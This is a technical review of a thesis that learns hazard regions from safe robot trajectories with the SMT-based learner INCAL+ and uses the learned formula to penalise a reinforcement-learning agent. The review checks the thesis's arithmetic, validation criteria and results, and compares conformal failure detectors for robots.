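She scales θ by the largest nearest-neighbour distance in the data instead of the average, so the most isolated position sets the size of every box on the floor. For example, if 1,000 positions were scattered at random over her largest floor (5 × 5), the average distance to the nearest neighbour would be about 0.08 and the largest about 0.23. A multiplier of 1.5 would then give θ = 0.35. The hazards on that floor were 0.4 units across, so a box around a position just outside the middle of one edge would reach most of the way to the other side, and boxes from all four sides would cover the hazard. The search can still reach useful values by lowering the multiplier, but its first few successes may give no information about where the hazards are. Real trajectories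 bunch together more than random points do, which probably widens the gap between the average and the largest distance.

She also replaces the solver's search for counterexamples with sampling. Her program draws as many random points on the floor as there are visited positions and labels those outside Bθ as unsafe. Morettin and colleagues allow sampled points to speed up the start, but they still run the solver's check at the end. Without that check, the formula may accept a patch far from any visited position because no random point landed there. The ten hazards cover 1.6 of the floor's 25 square units, or 6.4%. Of 1,000 random points, about 64 would fall inside hazards, or about six per hazard, and fewer of these would be labeled unsafe if boxes covered part of the hazards.

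The third change is a tolerance for errors. INCAL and INCAL+ assume clean data, and Morettin lists noisy observations as an open problem. Tortoioli accepts a formula once its errors number no more than 20% of the visited positions. This helps if a few positions are wrong or awkwardly placed, but it also allows errors on the unsafe points. With 1,000 visited positions, a formula may make 200 errors, while the hazards contain only about 64 of the sampled unsafe points. The formula "true" would pass this test unless the program had also sampled, and labelled unsafe, well over 100 points on safe floor that the robot never visited. The learner avoids returning "true" mainly because the solver must fit the first active set exactly. If that set contains points from only two or three hazards, a formula that labels the others safe can still pass.

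Finally, she starts the search at one clause and four half-spaces, which is enough for one square hazard. She measures complexity as 3k + h, so that the number of half-spaces grows faster than the number of clauses. Kolb and colleagues had already used these weights in one of their tests because extra clauses slowed the solver so much.

By this measure the search starts at 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, and ten square hazards come to 3 × 10 + 40 = 70. If the search tries every pair with at least one clause and four half-spaces, in increasing order of this measure, it has to reject 693 pairs before it reaches 70. With 1,000 seconds per value of θ, that leaves about 1.4 seconds for each pair. Ten triangles would be enough and come to 60, but ten clauses is still far more than the four at which INCAL began to run out of time.

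Tortoioli attributes her poor results on the ten-hazard floor to the algorithm being unable to raise k and h fast enough to reach the formula size it needs. The arithmetic supports this explanation, but the error tolerance suggests another. A search that accepts 200 errors may stop at a small formula because that formula is already within the tolerance, and a faster solver would not fix that. She found that the learner did better on small floors with few hazards and only 200 evenly spread positions, so she divided the larger floors into sub-areas. Both explanations fit this finding, because hazards that cover more of the floor also contain more of the sampled unsafe points.

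### How well INCAL+ recovers a known region

Morettin and colleagues tested the original version on artificial data, where they knew the true support. They generated random formulas over a mix of true/false and numerical variables, in 30 configurations of increasing difficulty with 20 formulas each. Each formula came with 500 training and 50 validation points, and each run of the learner was limited to 300 seconds. They measured error as the volume of the region where the learned and true formulas disagreed, which counts misses and false alarms equally.

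INCAL+ did substantially better than the baseline in every configuration, except for a few cases with four conditions per clause, where it ran out of time. The baseline was the range of each variable in the data. For positions on a floor, this is a single rectangle around all the visited positions, with no holes. Beating it shows that INCAL+ finds some of the structure inside the rectangle, but the baseline is about as weak as the formula "true", which accepts every state.

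The data were also easier to learn from than a robot's log. Each point was an independent draw from a distribution that covered the whole support, so the absence of points in a reasonably large patch was evidence that the patch lay outside the support.

On 18 real datasets whose true support was unknown, Morettin and colleagues found that the learned formula improved a probability model's predictions for new data, for both types of model they tried. A formula that wrongly excluded many new points would have sharply lowered the prediction score, so the improvement is some evidence that false alarms were rare. But on some datasets INCAL+ found nothing useful before it timed out, and they had to rerun it on the numerical variables alone.

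### Attempts to make it faster

The solver's running time is the main obstacle in all of these experiments, and several groups have since worked on it. *Clustering-Guided SMT(LRA) Learning* (Meywerk, Walter and colleagues, 2020) introduced SHREC, which groups the examples into a hierarchy of clusters and uses them to guide the search for a formula. One version, SHREC1, aims for better formulas, and the other, SHREC2, for shorter running times. In the paper's experiments, SHREC scaled significantly better than the best existing method, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Clustering seems well suited to hazards, because they are separate regions that a learner could handle one at a time. With positive-only data, though, the learner would have to cluster artificial unsafe points, which depend on θ.

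Another approach, presented in *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (2020), answers questions about the constraints directly from the examples, without first writing down a formula. It tolerates noise, which INCAL does not, but gives an engineer no formula to read.

Upreti and Belle (2025) combined an SMT solver with inductive logic programming, a family of methods that learn rules about objects and the relations between them. Their rules can express more than a formula over coordinates can. But like INCAL, their method learns from both positive and negative examples, so we would still have to add artificial unsafe points to a robot's log.

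Faster solvers would help all of these methods. Most SMT solvers make choices, detect contradictions and backtrack. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) instead extends *continuous local search*, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to violate fewer constraints. Earlier versions handled only true/false variables and were orders of magnitude faster than conventional solvers on selected problems.

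Local search would speed up INCAL+ when a suitable formula exists, but it generally cannot prove that a problem has no solution. INCAL+ needs such a proof before it raises k or h, and another to confirm that the finished formula accepts nothing outside the boxes. A practical version would probably use local search to propose formulas and a conventional solver to check them.

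## Choosing among candidate formulas with validation data

Tortoioli's search over θ could leave up to ten candidate formulas for the same floor. She chose among them using a score, introduced by Morettin and colleagues, that compares each candidate with the validation set of additional safe positions.

### The validation score

To score a formula χ, the program takes the θ that produced it and draws a box of that size around every validation position. It then adds two fractions:

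score = (area outside the boxes that χ accepts) / (total area outside the boxes) + (validation positions that χ rejects) / (all validation positions)

The method selects the formula with the lowest score. The first fraction estimates misses because the method assumes that floor far from every validation position is unsafe. The second estimates false alarms because the method also assumes that every validation position is safe.

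Both fractions are needed because a useless formula could get a perfect score on either one alone. The formula "true" accepts everything outside the boxes and rejects no validation positions, so it scores 1 + 0 = 1. A formula that lists the training positions covers no area but rejects every validation position that differs from them, so it scores about 0 + 1 = 1.

The second fraction can also reveal subtler mistakes. On the 3 × 3 floor with eight visited positions, INCAL+ stopped at a triangle that wrongly rejected 1.25 of the 8 square units of safe floor. If the robot then recorded 20 more safe positions at random, the chance that none of them fell in the rejected part would be (1 − 1.25/8)²⁰, or about 3%. Each position that fell there would add 0.05 to the triangle's score. The score cannot improve a formula, so this only helps if another value of θ has produced a better one.

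The second fraction of the score is probably misprinted in Morettin's doctoral thesis. As printed, it counts the validation positions that the formula accepts, so a formula that rejects the entire floor would get the best possible score, 0. Tortoioli counts the rejected positions, which fits the purpose of the score.

The two fractions have equal weight, but the same area of floor can change one much more than the other. Tortoioli's largest floor has ten hazards with a combined area of 1.6 square units, and 23.4 square units of safe floor. Suppose the boxes cover exactly the safe floor and the robot visits all of it evenly. Accepting one hazard then adds 0.16/1.6 = 0.1 to the score, while rejecting a patch of safe floor of the same size adds 0.16/23.4, or about 0.007. An engineer may want accepted hazards to count more, but here the extra weight comes from the size of the region outside the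 boxes, not from a judgement about harm.

### Comparing formulas found with different boxes

Because the score uses a different θ for each candidate, a formula found with large boxes is tested less strictly. In an invented example, a robot moves along a line from 0 to 10 with a hazard between 4 and 6, and its recorded safe positions fill the rest of the line. The search returns two candidates. Candidate A, found with θ = 0.3, accepts x ≤ 4.3 or x ≥ 5.7. Candidate B, found with θ = 0.9, accepts x ≤ 4.9 or x ≥ 5.1.

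With θ = 0.3, the boxes around the safe positions extend 0.3 units into the hazard from each side and leave the stretch from 4.3 to 5.7 uncovered. Candidate A accepts none of that stretch and rejects no validation positions, so it scores 0. With θ = 0.9, the boxes leave only the stretch from 4.9 to 5.1 uncovered. Candidate B accepts none of it and also scores 0. The two candidates tie, although A accepts 30% of the hazard (0.6 of 2 units) and B accepts 90% (1.8 units).

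With θ = 0.3 for both candidates, B accepts 1.2 of the 1.4 uncovered units, so its score rises to about 0.86, while A's stays at 0. The table adds the correct formula, the formula "true" and two other measures that the criteria below use.

| Accepted part of the line | Hazard missed | Score with its own θ | Score with θ = 0.3 | Average log-likelihood | Length accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 4 or x ≥ 6 (correct) | 0% | 0 | 0 | −2.08 | 8 |
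| x ≤ 4.3 or x ≥ 5.7 (A) | 30% | 0 | 0 | −2.15 | 8.6 |
| x ≤ 4.9 or x ≥ 5.1 (B) | 90% | 0 | 0.86 | −2.28 | 9.8 |
| everything ("true") | 100% | undefined | 1 | −2.30 | 10 |

INCAL+ can return "true" only when the boxes cover the whole line, which happens once θ reaches 1. No region is then left outside the boxes, so the first fraction becomes 0/0 and the score is undefined. A program should discard such a candidate. When θ is just below 1, the fraction is defined but unstable. At θ = 0.9, the boxes leave 2% of the line uncovered. If the program estimated lengths from 1,000 random points, only about 20 would fall in that stretch, and each would move the score by 0.05.

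Collecting more data makes the ties more likely. As both samples grow, the boxes around the validation positions come to cover the same floor as the boxes around the training positions. The original INCAL+ accepts nothing outside the training boxes, so the first fraction approaches zero for every candidate, however large its θ. The second fraction usually falls too, because a small formula that accepts thousands of training positions will reject few new ones. Tortoioli's version can accept floor outside its own boxes. Her first fraction can be used to detect a run where this happens, but not to tell whether the boxes were too large.

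A simple remedy is to score every candidate with the same θ. Then, if two formulas accept all the validation positions and one accepts everything the other does and more, the larger one cannot get the lower score. This θ should be small, but large enough that the boxes around the validation positions leave few gaps in the floor area the robot uses.

### How many validation positions, and from where

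Those gaps depend on the size of the validation set. Morettin and colleagues used 50 validation points for every 500 training points in their tests on artificial data. Tortoioli used twice as many validation positions as training positions to make the boxes represent the safe floor better.

Her choice makes a large difference on a flat floor. Suppose 500 training positions lie at random on the safe part of the 3 × 3 floor, and θ is 1.5 times the average distance to the nearest neighbour, or about 0.08. Boxes of this size around 50 validation positions would cover only about 16% of the safe floor. The correct clause correctly accepts the other 84% too, so its score is about 0.87. With 1,000 validation positions, the boxes would cover about 96%, and the same clause would score about a quarter. Larger boxes also cover more of the gaps between validation positions, so a small validation set gives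 candidates with a large θ another undeserved advantage.

Tortoioli drew the training and validation positions from the same pool of recorded trajectories and does not describe splitting them by episode. Such a split usually matters because two positions a few steps apart are almost the same place, so a formula that accepts one will nearly always accept the other. The validation set therefore makes the formula look better than it is.

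This effect was probably small in her data, because each agent's filtered pool still held 56,000 to 77,000 positions. If she took 1,000 of them for training, only about 3% of the validation positions would come directly before or after a training position. The overlap would be much greater with a few long human demonstrations, so in that case an engineer should set aside whole demonstrations for validation.

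A more serious weakness is that one policy produced all the episodes. If it never visits a safe corner, that corner is missing from both the training and validation data, however the engineer splits the episodes. A formula that correctly accepts the corner then scores worse than one that rejects it. No criterion computed from safe positions alone can distinguish such a corner from a hazard.

### Criteria that reward a smaller region

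Morettin and colleagues used a different criterion when they needed a complete probability distribution, not only its support. They first fitted a density, a function that is high where data points are common and low where they are rare. For each candidate formula, they set the density to zero wherever the formula was false and increased it elsewhere to keep the total probability at 1. They then chose the formula that gave the validation points the highest *log-likelihood*, the sum of the logarithms of the density at those points.

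On the line from 0 to 10, a formula with uniform density over the region it accepts has a density of 1/L, where L is the region's length. Each validation position then contributes −ln L to the log-likelihood, which is −2.15 for candidate A and −2.28 for candidate B. Over 50 positions, this difference of 0.13 makes the data about 680 times as likely under A as under B. The correct formula has a higher likelihood than either. Log-likelihood thus separates candidates that tie on the validation score, without using θ.

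Log-likelihood penalizes rejected positions much more heavily than the validation score, which worsens by only 0.02 when a formula rejects one position in 50. A rejected validation position has a density of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single rejection eliminates a candidate. If that position came from an agent that had strayed into a hazard, the criterion would eliminate the formulas that correctly excluded it. When Morettin and colleagues measured log-likelihood on the real datasets, they replaced the infinite penalty with a large negative constant. This reduces the problem, but the user must choose the size of the penalty.

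In these experiments, however, they had already run INCAL+ on the training and validation points together. Every finished formula therefore accepted every validation point, so the validation set could no longer be used to detect a formula that was too tight. When the method rescales the density by the same factor everywhere, it selects the formula that excludes the most probability. The selection step therefore gave no protection against false alarms. This overlap doesn't undermine the reported improvement, because the final comparison used a separate test set.

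Log-likelihood also depends on the fitted density. If the density is already close to zero inside a hazard, a formula that excludes the hazard scores almost the same as one that doesn't, because excluding it removes very little probability mass. That may be acceptable for predicting where the robot goes, but a robot that uses the formula as a safety rule needs the hazard excluded even if the agent that produced the data almost never went near it.

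Neither criterion penalises complexity, which INCAL+ controls separately by minimising k + h for each θ. The *minimum description length* principle accounts for both fit and complexity by favouring the formula that gives the shortest total description of the formula and the data. Describing one position on the line to a fixed precision takes log₂ L bits plus a constant, so candidate A saves log₂(9.8/8.6), or about 0.19 bits per position, compared with B. Over 1,000 positions it saves about 190 bits. If writing down an inequality takes 20 bits, a formula that fits as tightly as A could contain nine more inequalities than B and still give a shorter total description. The principle thus allows a more complex formula when there is more data to support it, whereas INCAL+ selects the smallest valid formula regardless of the number of positions.

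Minimizing description length would not have corrected the triangle on the 3 × 3 floor, though. The triangle has one fewer inequality than the correct clause and accepts 6.75 square units instead of 8, so it shortens the descriptions of both the formula and the eight positions. Only safe positions in the area it wrongly rejects would count against it.

Another option is to fix the share of validation positions that a formula must accept and choose the formula with the smallest area among those that qualify. Repeating this for every share gives a *mass-volume curve*, which shows the area a method must accept to cover each share of the positions. If the share is 100%, candidate A beats candidate B because it accepts 8.6 units against 9.8. If it is 95%, a formula can score better than the correct one by rejecting some safe floor. For example, x ≤ 3.8 or x ≥ 6.2 accepts 95% of the safe positions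 and a length of 7.6. A robot's positions are less evenly spread than this, so a formula loses the least coverage by rejecting floor where the robot rarely goes, which may include a narrow passage it needs to reach some of its goals.

### Calibrating an alarm on successful runs

*Conformal calibration* shows how often the formula will raise a false alarm in use, under an assumption about future runs. Choosing a share of positions to accept doesn't show this. The method has become common in robot failure detection, where a monitor raises an alarm if a robot's run seems to be going wrong. Failure here usually means that the robot fails at its task, for example by dropping an object, and need not involve a hazardous place.

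The monitor computes an *anomaly score* at each step, which is higher the less the situation resembles successful runs. An engineer then chooses the alarm threshold as follows:

1. Record N successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Take the highest anomaly score from each run.
3. Sort these N values from smallest to largest.
4. For a target false-alarm rate α, use the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

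With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest value, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which happens 5% of the time. This argument works for any anomaly score, even a very poor one, as long as the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

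The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, the threshold is the largest of the 19 values, and the actual false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 99 runs, that chance falls to about 2.5%. With fewer than 19, no recorded value is high enough to guarantee that average.

The procedure does not limit how many failures the monitor misses, because it uses no failed runs. If the anomaly score were a random number unrelated to the robot's behavior, calibration would still limit false alarms to 5%, and the monitor would catch about 5% of failures.

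The same procedure could set θ for INCAL+. For each of 99 held-out safe episodes, an engineer would measure the distance from each position to the nearest training position and record the largest. If θ were set to the 95th smallest of these recorded distances, a new safe episode would stay inside the boxes at least 95% of the time, provided it was exchangeable with the others. This guarantee would not extend to the formula, which may reject unvisited floor inside the boxes.

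Calibrating whole episodes is also stricter than counting rejected positions. Rejecting 1% of positions adds only 0.01 to the validation score, but if those rejections were independent, about 87% of episodes with 200 stored positions would contain at least one. In practice the rejections would cluster and affect fewer episodes, but the validation score doesn't show how many.

### Robot failure detectors trained only on successes

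Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested several anomaly scores on robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations. They trained the scores on successful demonstrations and used successful runs to calibrate thresholds that vary over the course of a task. One of the two best scores came from *random network distillation*, in which a neural network learns to copy the output of a frozen network with random weights. The copy is accurate only on familiar inputs, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the anomaly score.

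They report an average best balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so a monitor that never raises an alarm gets 50%. "Best" appears to mean the strongest of their scores in each setting. An engineer with only successful runs could not have identified that score, so the figures are probably higher than a score chosen in advance would achieve.

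The guarantee on false alarms did not hold when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues had a real robot fold a crumpled towel next to a spatula it had never seen, and wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, some monitors flagged most of the successful runs. The robot had moved slowly or jerkily in these runs, and its anomaly scores were higher than in ordinary successes. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but this requires knowing that conditions have changed and collecting new runs.

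*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets each threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration runs' highest scores, which should leave about 90% of successful runs unflagged. But one of the methods it compares left only 39.8% of successful real-world runs unflagged. A gap that large suggests that the test runs differed from the calibration runs or that there were very few calibration runs.

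That method was a version of random network distillation from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), where it was not intended to raise alarms alone. The paper combines it with a measure of how uncertain the robot is about its next actions, and the monitor raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene therefore causes no alarm if the robot's uncertainty stays below its threshold. This keeps the bound on false alarms, because the monitor can't raise an alarm more often than either score alone. For the same reason, it can't catch more failures than either score alone with the same thresholds.

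The most detailed figures on missed failures come from surgical robotics. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations of four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. The model learns to predict the camera image four steps ahead from recent images and the robot's next commands. The anomaly score measures how far the actual image departs from the prediction. They calibrated the monitor for each task on 19 successful runs, with a false-alarm target of 5%, then tested it on 80 further successes and 320 failures of 20 kinds.

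With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successes. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, it caught 46.2% of the failures and raised no false alarms. A score that measured the model's uncertainty about its own prediction caught 1.6% of the failures with the fixed camera and raised false alarms in 1.2% of the successes. All three monitors had the same training data, calibration procedure and guarantee.

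The figure of 95.6% also depends on which failures the researchers tested. They caused 230 of the 320 deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open or moving the needle. The wrist camera caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 failures that the robot produced by itself. The fixed camera caught 56.5% and 20%, respectively.

Huang and colleagues could rank the cameras only because they had failures to test them on. On the 80 successful runs alone, the fixed camera would have looked better, because it raised no false alarms and the wrist camera raised two. But the fixed camera missed more than half of the failures.

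## How well the method did in simulated robot navigation

Tortoioli tested the method on three types of floor. The easiest measured 3 × 3 units and had three hazards, each 0.6 units across. Another was the same size but had five hazards, each 0.4 units across. The hardest measured 5 × 5 units and had ten hazards, also 0.4 units across. She trained three agents on each type, placing the hazards at random each time, for a total of nine layouts.

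Her table of settings lists three hazards of 0.6 units for the largest floor, but her text and captions give ten of 0.4 units. The scores below fit ten hazards better, so the table is probably wrong.

The simulator's source code supports the suspicion that the hazards she describes as squares were circles. In *engine.py*, the setting she describes as half the side length is the radius of a flat cylinder. The documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator's successor, also bases the hazard cost on distance. If she scored her formulas against squares, a formula that matched every circle exactly would appear to miss 21% of the hazard area. The areas below assume squares, as she describes.

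### How she scored the formulas

For each learned formula, Tortoioli drew 50,000 random points on the floor and checked whether the formula labeled each one correctly as safe or unsafe. The share of correct labels would be a poor measure here because most of the floor is safe. On the ten-hazard floor, the hazards cover 1.6 of 25 square units, so the formula "true", which labels every point safe, is correct 93.6% of the time.

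She used the *F1 score* instead, which she calculated once for the safe points and once for the unsafe points, then averaged. For either class,

F1 = 2C / (2C + misses + false alarms)

where C is the number of points in that class that the formula labels correctly. A perfect formula scores 1. The errors in the denominator are the same for both classes, but C is much smaller for the unsafe points, so the same errors lower the unsafe score much more.

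When areas replace point counts, the formula "true" on the ten-hazard floor scores 2 × 23.4 / (2 × 23.4 + 1.6) = 0.967 on the safe class and 0 on the unsafe class, because it identifies no unsafe points. Its average score is 0.483 on this floor, 0.468 on the floor with three hazards, and 0.477 on the floor with five.

A formula that rejected the right amount of floor in random places would get an F1 score of about 0.5 on average, so a score near 0.5 means the formula has learned almost nothing about where the hazards are.

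Unlike Morettin and colleagues, Tortoioli gives no trivial baseline, so readers must work out these figures to interpret her scores.

### Formulas that missed every hazard

She first ran the learner on whole floors, with three sample sizes for each type. The smallest was her estimate, by eye, of how many positions were needed for the hazards to show up as gaps. The table gives the average F1 over three layouts, with the number of visited positions in brackets.

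| Floor | Formula "true" | Smallest sample | Middle sample | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hazards | 0.468 | 0.689 (500) | 0.641 (800) | 0.770 (1,000) |
| 5 hazards | 0.477 | 0.573 (800) | 0.546 (1,000) | 0.583 (1,500) |
| 10 hazards | 0.483 | 0.481 (1,000) | 0.480 (1,500) | 0.523 (2,000) |

The 0.583 is the average of the three scores she lists for that case. She prints 0.592, which must be an error.

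The learner found some of the structure on the three-hazard floor, but its results were erratic. With 800 positions, it scored 0.820 on one layout and 0.501 on another. On the five-hazard floor, one run with 1,500 positions scored 0.469, slightly worse than accepting everything. Overall, 12 of the 27 runs scored below 0.52.

On the ten-hazard floor, scores ranged from 0.475 to 0.597, and four of the nine runs scored 0.480. A formula that located one hazard perfectly and accepted everything else would score 0.576. The best run did only slightly better than that, and the runs that scored 0.480 found essentially none of the hazards. Tortoioli notes that many formulas for this floor identified no hazards.

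With 1,500 positions, all three runs scored 0.480, although the hazards were in different places each time. The learner probably returned "true", or something equivalent, in all three. The expected score for "true" is 0.483, and with 50,000 test points, a gap of 0.003 is too large to be chance. The gap would disappear if the hazards covered 7.7% of the tested area instead of 6.4%, so the tested area may have been slightly smaller than the full floor.

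Tortoioli's explanation is that the search raised k and h too slowly. This explains why she didn't get a good formula, but not why the program accepted one that misses all ten hazards. In her pseudocode, a search that runs out of time returns no formula, so every formula she scored must have passed the program's acceptance test, and a slow solver can't cause a bad formula to pass.

The 20% error tolerance could let the method miss the hazards. With 1,500 visited positions, it allows 300 errors, and only about 96 of the program's random points would fall inside hazards.

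Large boxes could have the same effect, because they can cover the hazards and leave few or no points there for the program to label unsafe. The search then tries smaller boxes, but if those attempts time out, only the formula found with the large boxes remains as a candidate.

Both explanations are inferences from the pseudocode. She doesn't report the values of k and h for the formulas she selected, which would help to test these explanations. If the formulas had only one clause and four half-spaces, the values at which her search starts, the acceptance test was probably too easy to pass. One remedy would be to apply the tolerance to safe and unsafe points separately, so that a formula could get at most 19 of the 96 hazard points wrong.

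### Learning one small area at a time

On the simpler test floors with 200 evenly spread positions, the learner had reached an F1 of about 0.87. Tortoioli therefore divided each full floor into square cells and ran the procedure separately in each, using 200 visited positions from that cell. The 3 × 3 floors had four cells, each 1.5 units across, and the 5 × 5 floor had 16 cells, each 1.25 units across. Her printed procedure would produce nine and 25 cells instead, because it divides the floor's side by a minimum cell size of 1. A cell contained about one hazard on average, so a single clause was often enough.

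The next step was to join the cell formulas into one. She describes the result as their union, which means joining them with "or". Taken literally, this doesn't work. Suppose the left cell contains hazard A and the right cell contains hazard B, so their formulas are "outside A" and "outside B". A robot in the middle of A is outside B, so it satisfies "outside A or outside B". The same is true in the middle of B, so every point on the floor satisfies the combined formula.

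Each formula has to apply only in its own cell:

(in the left cell ∧ outside A) ∨ (in the right cell ∧ outside B)

Her program must have done something equivalent, because it scored far higher than a formula that accepts everything. But the restriction makes the formula longer. In conjunctive normal form, the clause for A becomes "not in the left cell, or outside A", which adds as many as four inequalities for the cell's borders.

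The borders can also cut through hazards, and the formula then needs a clause for each piece. If a hazard's centre were equally likely to be anywhere on the largest floor, there would be a 42% chance of a border crossing it. *Clustering-Guided SMT(LRA) Learning* also breaks up the learning problem, but it groups the examples by similarity, which might avoid some of these cuts.

The division into cells improved the results on every type of floor. The table gives averages over three layouts. *Recall* is the share of the hazard area that the formula rejects, and *precision* is the share of the rejected area that is hazard. The last two columns convert these figures into areas.

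| Floor | F1 | Recall | Precision | Hazard missed (square units) | Safe floor rejected (square units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hazards | 0.848 | 0.781 | 0.734 | 0.24 of 1.08 | 0.31 of 7.92 |
| 5 hazards | 0.771 | 0.722 | 0.645 | 0.22 of 0.80 | 0.32 of 8.20 |
| 10 hazards | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.547 | 0.24 of 1.60 | 1.12 of 23.40 |

Tortoioli reports an average F1 gain of 0.21 over all the earlier runs taken together. Compared with the best earlier sample size for each type of floor, the gains are 0.08, 0.19 and 0.25.

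Both 3 × 3 floors now used 800 positions in total, which was also one of the earlier sample sizes. At that size, F1 rose from 0.641 to 0.848 on the three-hazard floor and from 0.573 to 0.771 on the five-hazard floor. More data can't explain these gains, although taking 200 positions from every cell also spread them more evenly. On the ten-hazard floor, she used 3,200 positions instead of at most 2,000, so the extra data may have contributed.

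The results also became more consistent. The standard deviation of F1 across layouts was at most 0.02 for each floor type, compared with up to 0.133 in the earlier cases.

Smaller cells probably helped partly by reducing the number of clauses the solver had to find at once, which supports Tortoioli's explanation for the earlier failures. On the largest floor, they also shrank the boxes. She sets θ from the largest gap between neighbouring positions, so an isolated position now enlarges the boxes only in its own cell. For 200 random positions in one of these cells, the largest gap would be about 0.12 units, compared with about 0.2 for 1,500 positions spread over the whole floor.

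Using cells did not solve the problem with the tolerance, however. The tolerance allows 40 errors per cell, but a single hazard in a cell of the largest floor would contain only about 20 of the 200 random points. The formula "true" could therefore still pass in some cells, which may explain some of the remaining misses.

The new procedure allowed up to eight attempts of 180 seconds each per cell, or 6.4 hours for 16 cells. The original limit was ten attempts of 1,000 seconds each, or 2.8 hours. In practice, the ten-hazard floor took less time than before because the solver finished small problems quickly. The cells are independent, so Tortoioli suggests running them in parallel.

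### What the new formulas still got wrong

On the three-hazard floor, the formulas missed about 22% of the hazard area, and about 27% of the area they rejected was safe. On the five-hazard floor, the figures were 28% and 36%. On the ten-hazard floor, the formulas missed only 15% of the hazard area, but 45% of the area they rejected was safe.

The ten-hazard formulas found more of the hazard area by rejecting more of the floor. Their errors add up to about 1.37 square units, not much less than the 1.6 square units that the formula "true" gets wrong. This could still be a large improvement for a robot, because most of the errors are now false alarms instead of missed hazards. But the share of correct verdicts rises only from 93.6% to about 94.5%, so someone who measured only that share might conclude that the method had achieved very little.

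Tortoioli attributes the low precision to the uneven spread of the data. The rejected regions were somewhat wider than the hazards and probably off-centre. The simulator's default settings in *engine.py* may have contributed, because they keep a goal's centre at least 0.8 units from the centre of any hazard and 0.4 units from the edge of the floor. If she kept these defaults, the robot never had a goal right beside a hazard, so it recorded positions there only when it passed by on its way elsewhere.

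Recall also doesn't show where the misses are. A recall of 0.847 could mean that each formula missed a rim about 0.016 units wide around all ten hazards, or that it found eight hazards exactly, missed one completely and missed half of another. The rim would hardly matter to a robot that keeps a small distance from predicted hazards, but the robot could drive straight through a hazard that the formula missed completely. Tortoioli reports only the overall area, not how many hazards each formula missed entirely.

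Her figures are also slightly inconsistent. Given the recall and precision in the table and the hazard areas in her description, the average F1 should be about 0.86, 0.82 and 0.82 instead of 0.848, 0.771 and 0.769. The square-unit figures are therefore approximate, especially for false alarms.

### Training a second agent with the formula

Tortoioli trained the second agent on the same floor as the first, with the same reward and cost settings apart from the penalty based on the formula.

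The 32 points that the program checks around the robot lie on two circles, one with a radius equal to the average distance the first agent travelled in a step and the other with twice that radius. The penalty is

p = P × (number of points that fail the formula) / 32

where P sets the size of the largest possible penalty. She chose P = 0.1. If the robot approaches a predicted hazard and eight of the 32 points fall inside it, the penalty is 0.1 × 8/32 = 0.025 for that step. If all 32 points fall inside, it is 0.1.

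These penalties are small compared with the one point the robot earns for reaching a goal, but large compared with its average reward per step, because it reaches goals only occasionally. On the ten-hazard floor, the first agents earned about 14 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, or 0.014 per step. A penalty of 0.025 exceeds that average, and the maximum penalty is about seven times the average. When she raised P to 0.2 or 0.5, the agents avoided hazards even better, but training became less stable and they failed to learn to reach the goal.

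A penalty like this can leave room for some errors in the formula, which treating the formula as a strict rule would not. If the formula wrongly rejects a patch of safe floor, the robot can still cross it and lose only a little reward. If the formula misses the rim of a hazard, the outer circle may still reach the part that the formula does reject.

The second agents trained for 5 million steps, half as many as the first. The penalty made each step 10% to 15% slower to compute, so their training took a little over half as long. This doesn't include the time to train the first agent and learn the formula.

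Tortoioli tested each second agent for 500 episodes. The table gives averages over three layouts. As before, the first agents' figures come from subtraction.

| Floor | Safe episodes, first agents | Safe episodes, second agents | Gain (percentage points) | Average cost, first agents | Average cost, second agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hazards | 69.5% | 84.1% | 14.6 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 hazards | 62.9% | 78.6% | 15.7 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
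| 10 hazards | 70.2% | 78.9% | 8.7 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

All nine second agents had more safe episodes, meaning episodes with a cost of zero, than the agents they replaced, by 7.1 to 23.6 points. If retraining were as likely to make an agent worse as better, the chance of all nine improving would be 1 in 512. Judging by her training curves, the agents earned about as much reward as before, so they did not become safer simply by no longer pursuing the goals. On the floors with five and ten hazards, more than one episode in five still included a violation.

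The figures for the first agents on the ten-hazard floor are uncertain. Elsewhere in the thesis, Tortoioli gives their average as 68.5% safe episodes and a cost of 4.5, perhaps from a separate round of tests. Those figures would raise the gain in safe episodes from 8.7 points to 10.4 but make the reduction in cost smaller.

It is also unclear what the costs measure. She describes a cost that increases as the robot goes deeper into a hazard, but by default *engine.py* records a cost of 1 for any step with a violation, however deep the robot is. She doesn't mention turning this setting off. If she left it on, an average cost of 3 means the robot spent three steps per episode inside hazards, on average. The share of safe episodes doesn't depend on this setting, so it is the more reliable result.

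### Missing controls

The second agents were safer than the first, but the results do not show how much of the improvement came from knowing where the hazards were. Training a second agent with a randomly placed formula would help to answer this, because that agent would face a similar penalty in the wrong places. If it improved almost as much, the information in the learned formula could not be the main reason for the gain.

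Another useful control would be an agent trained with the true hazard layout in place of the learned formula. Comparing its results with the second agent's would show how much the formula's errors hurt performance. Without this comparison, one can't tell whether an F1 of 0.77 is good enough or whether a better formula would have prevented many of the remaining violations.

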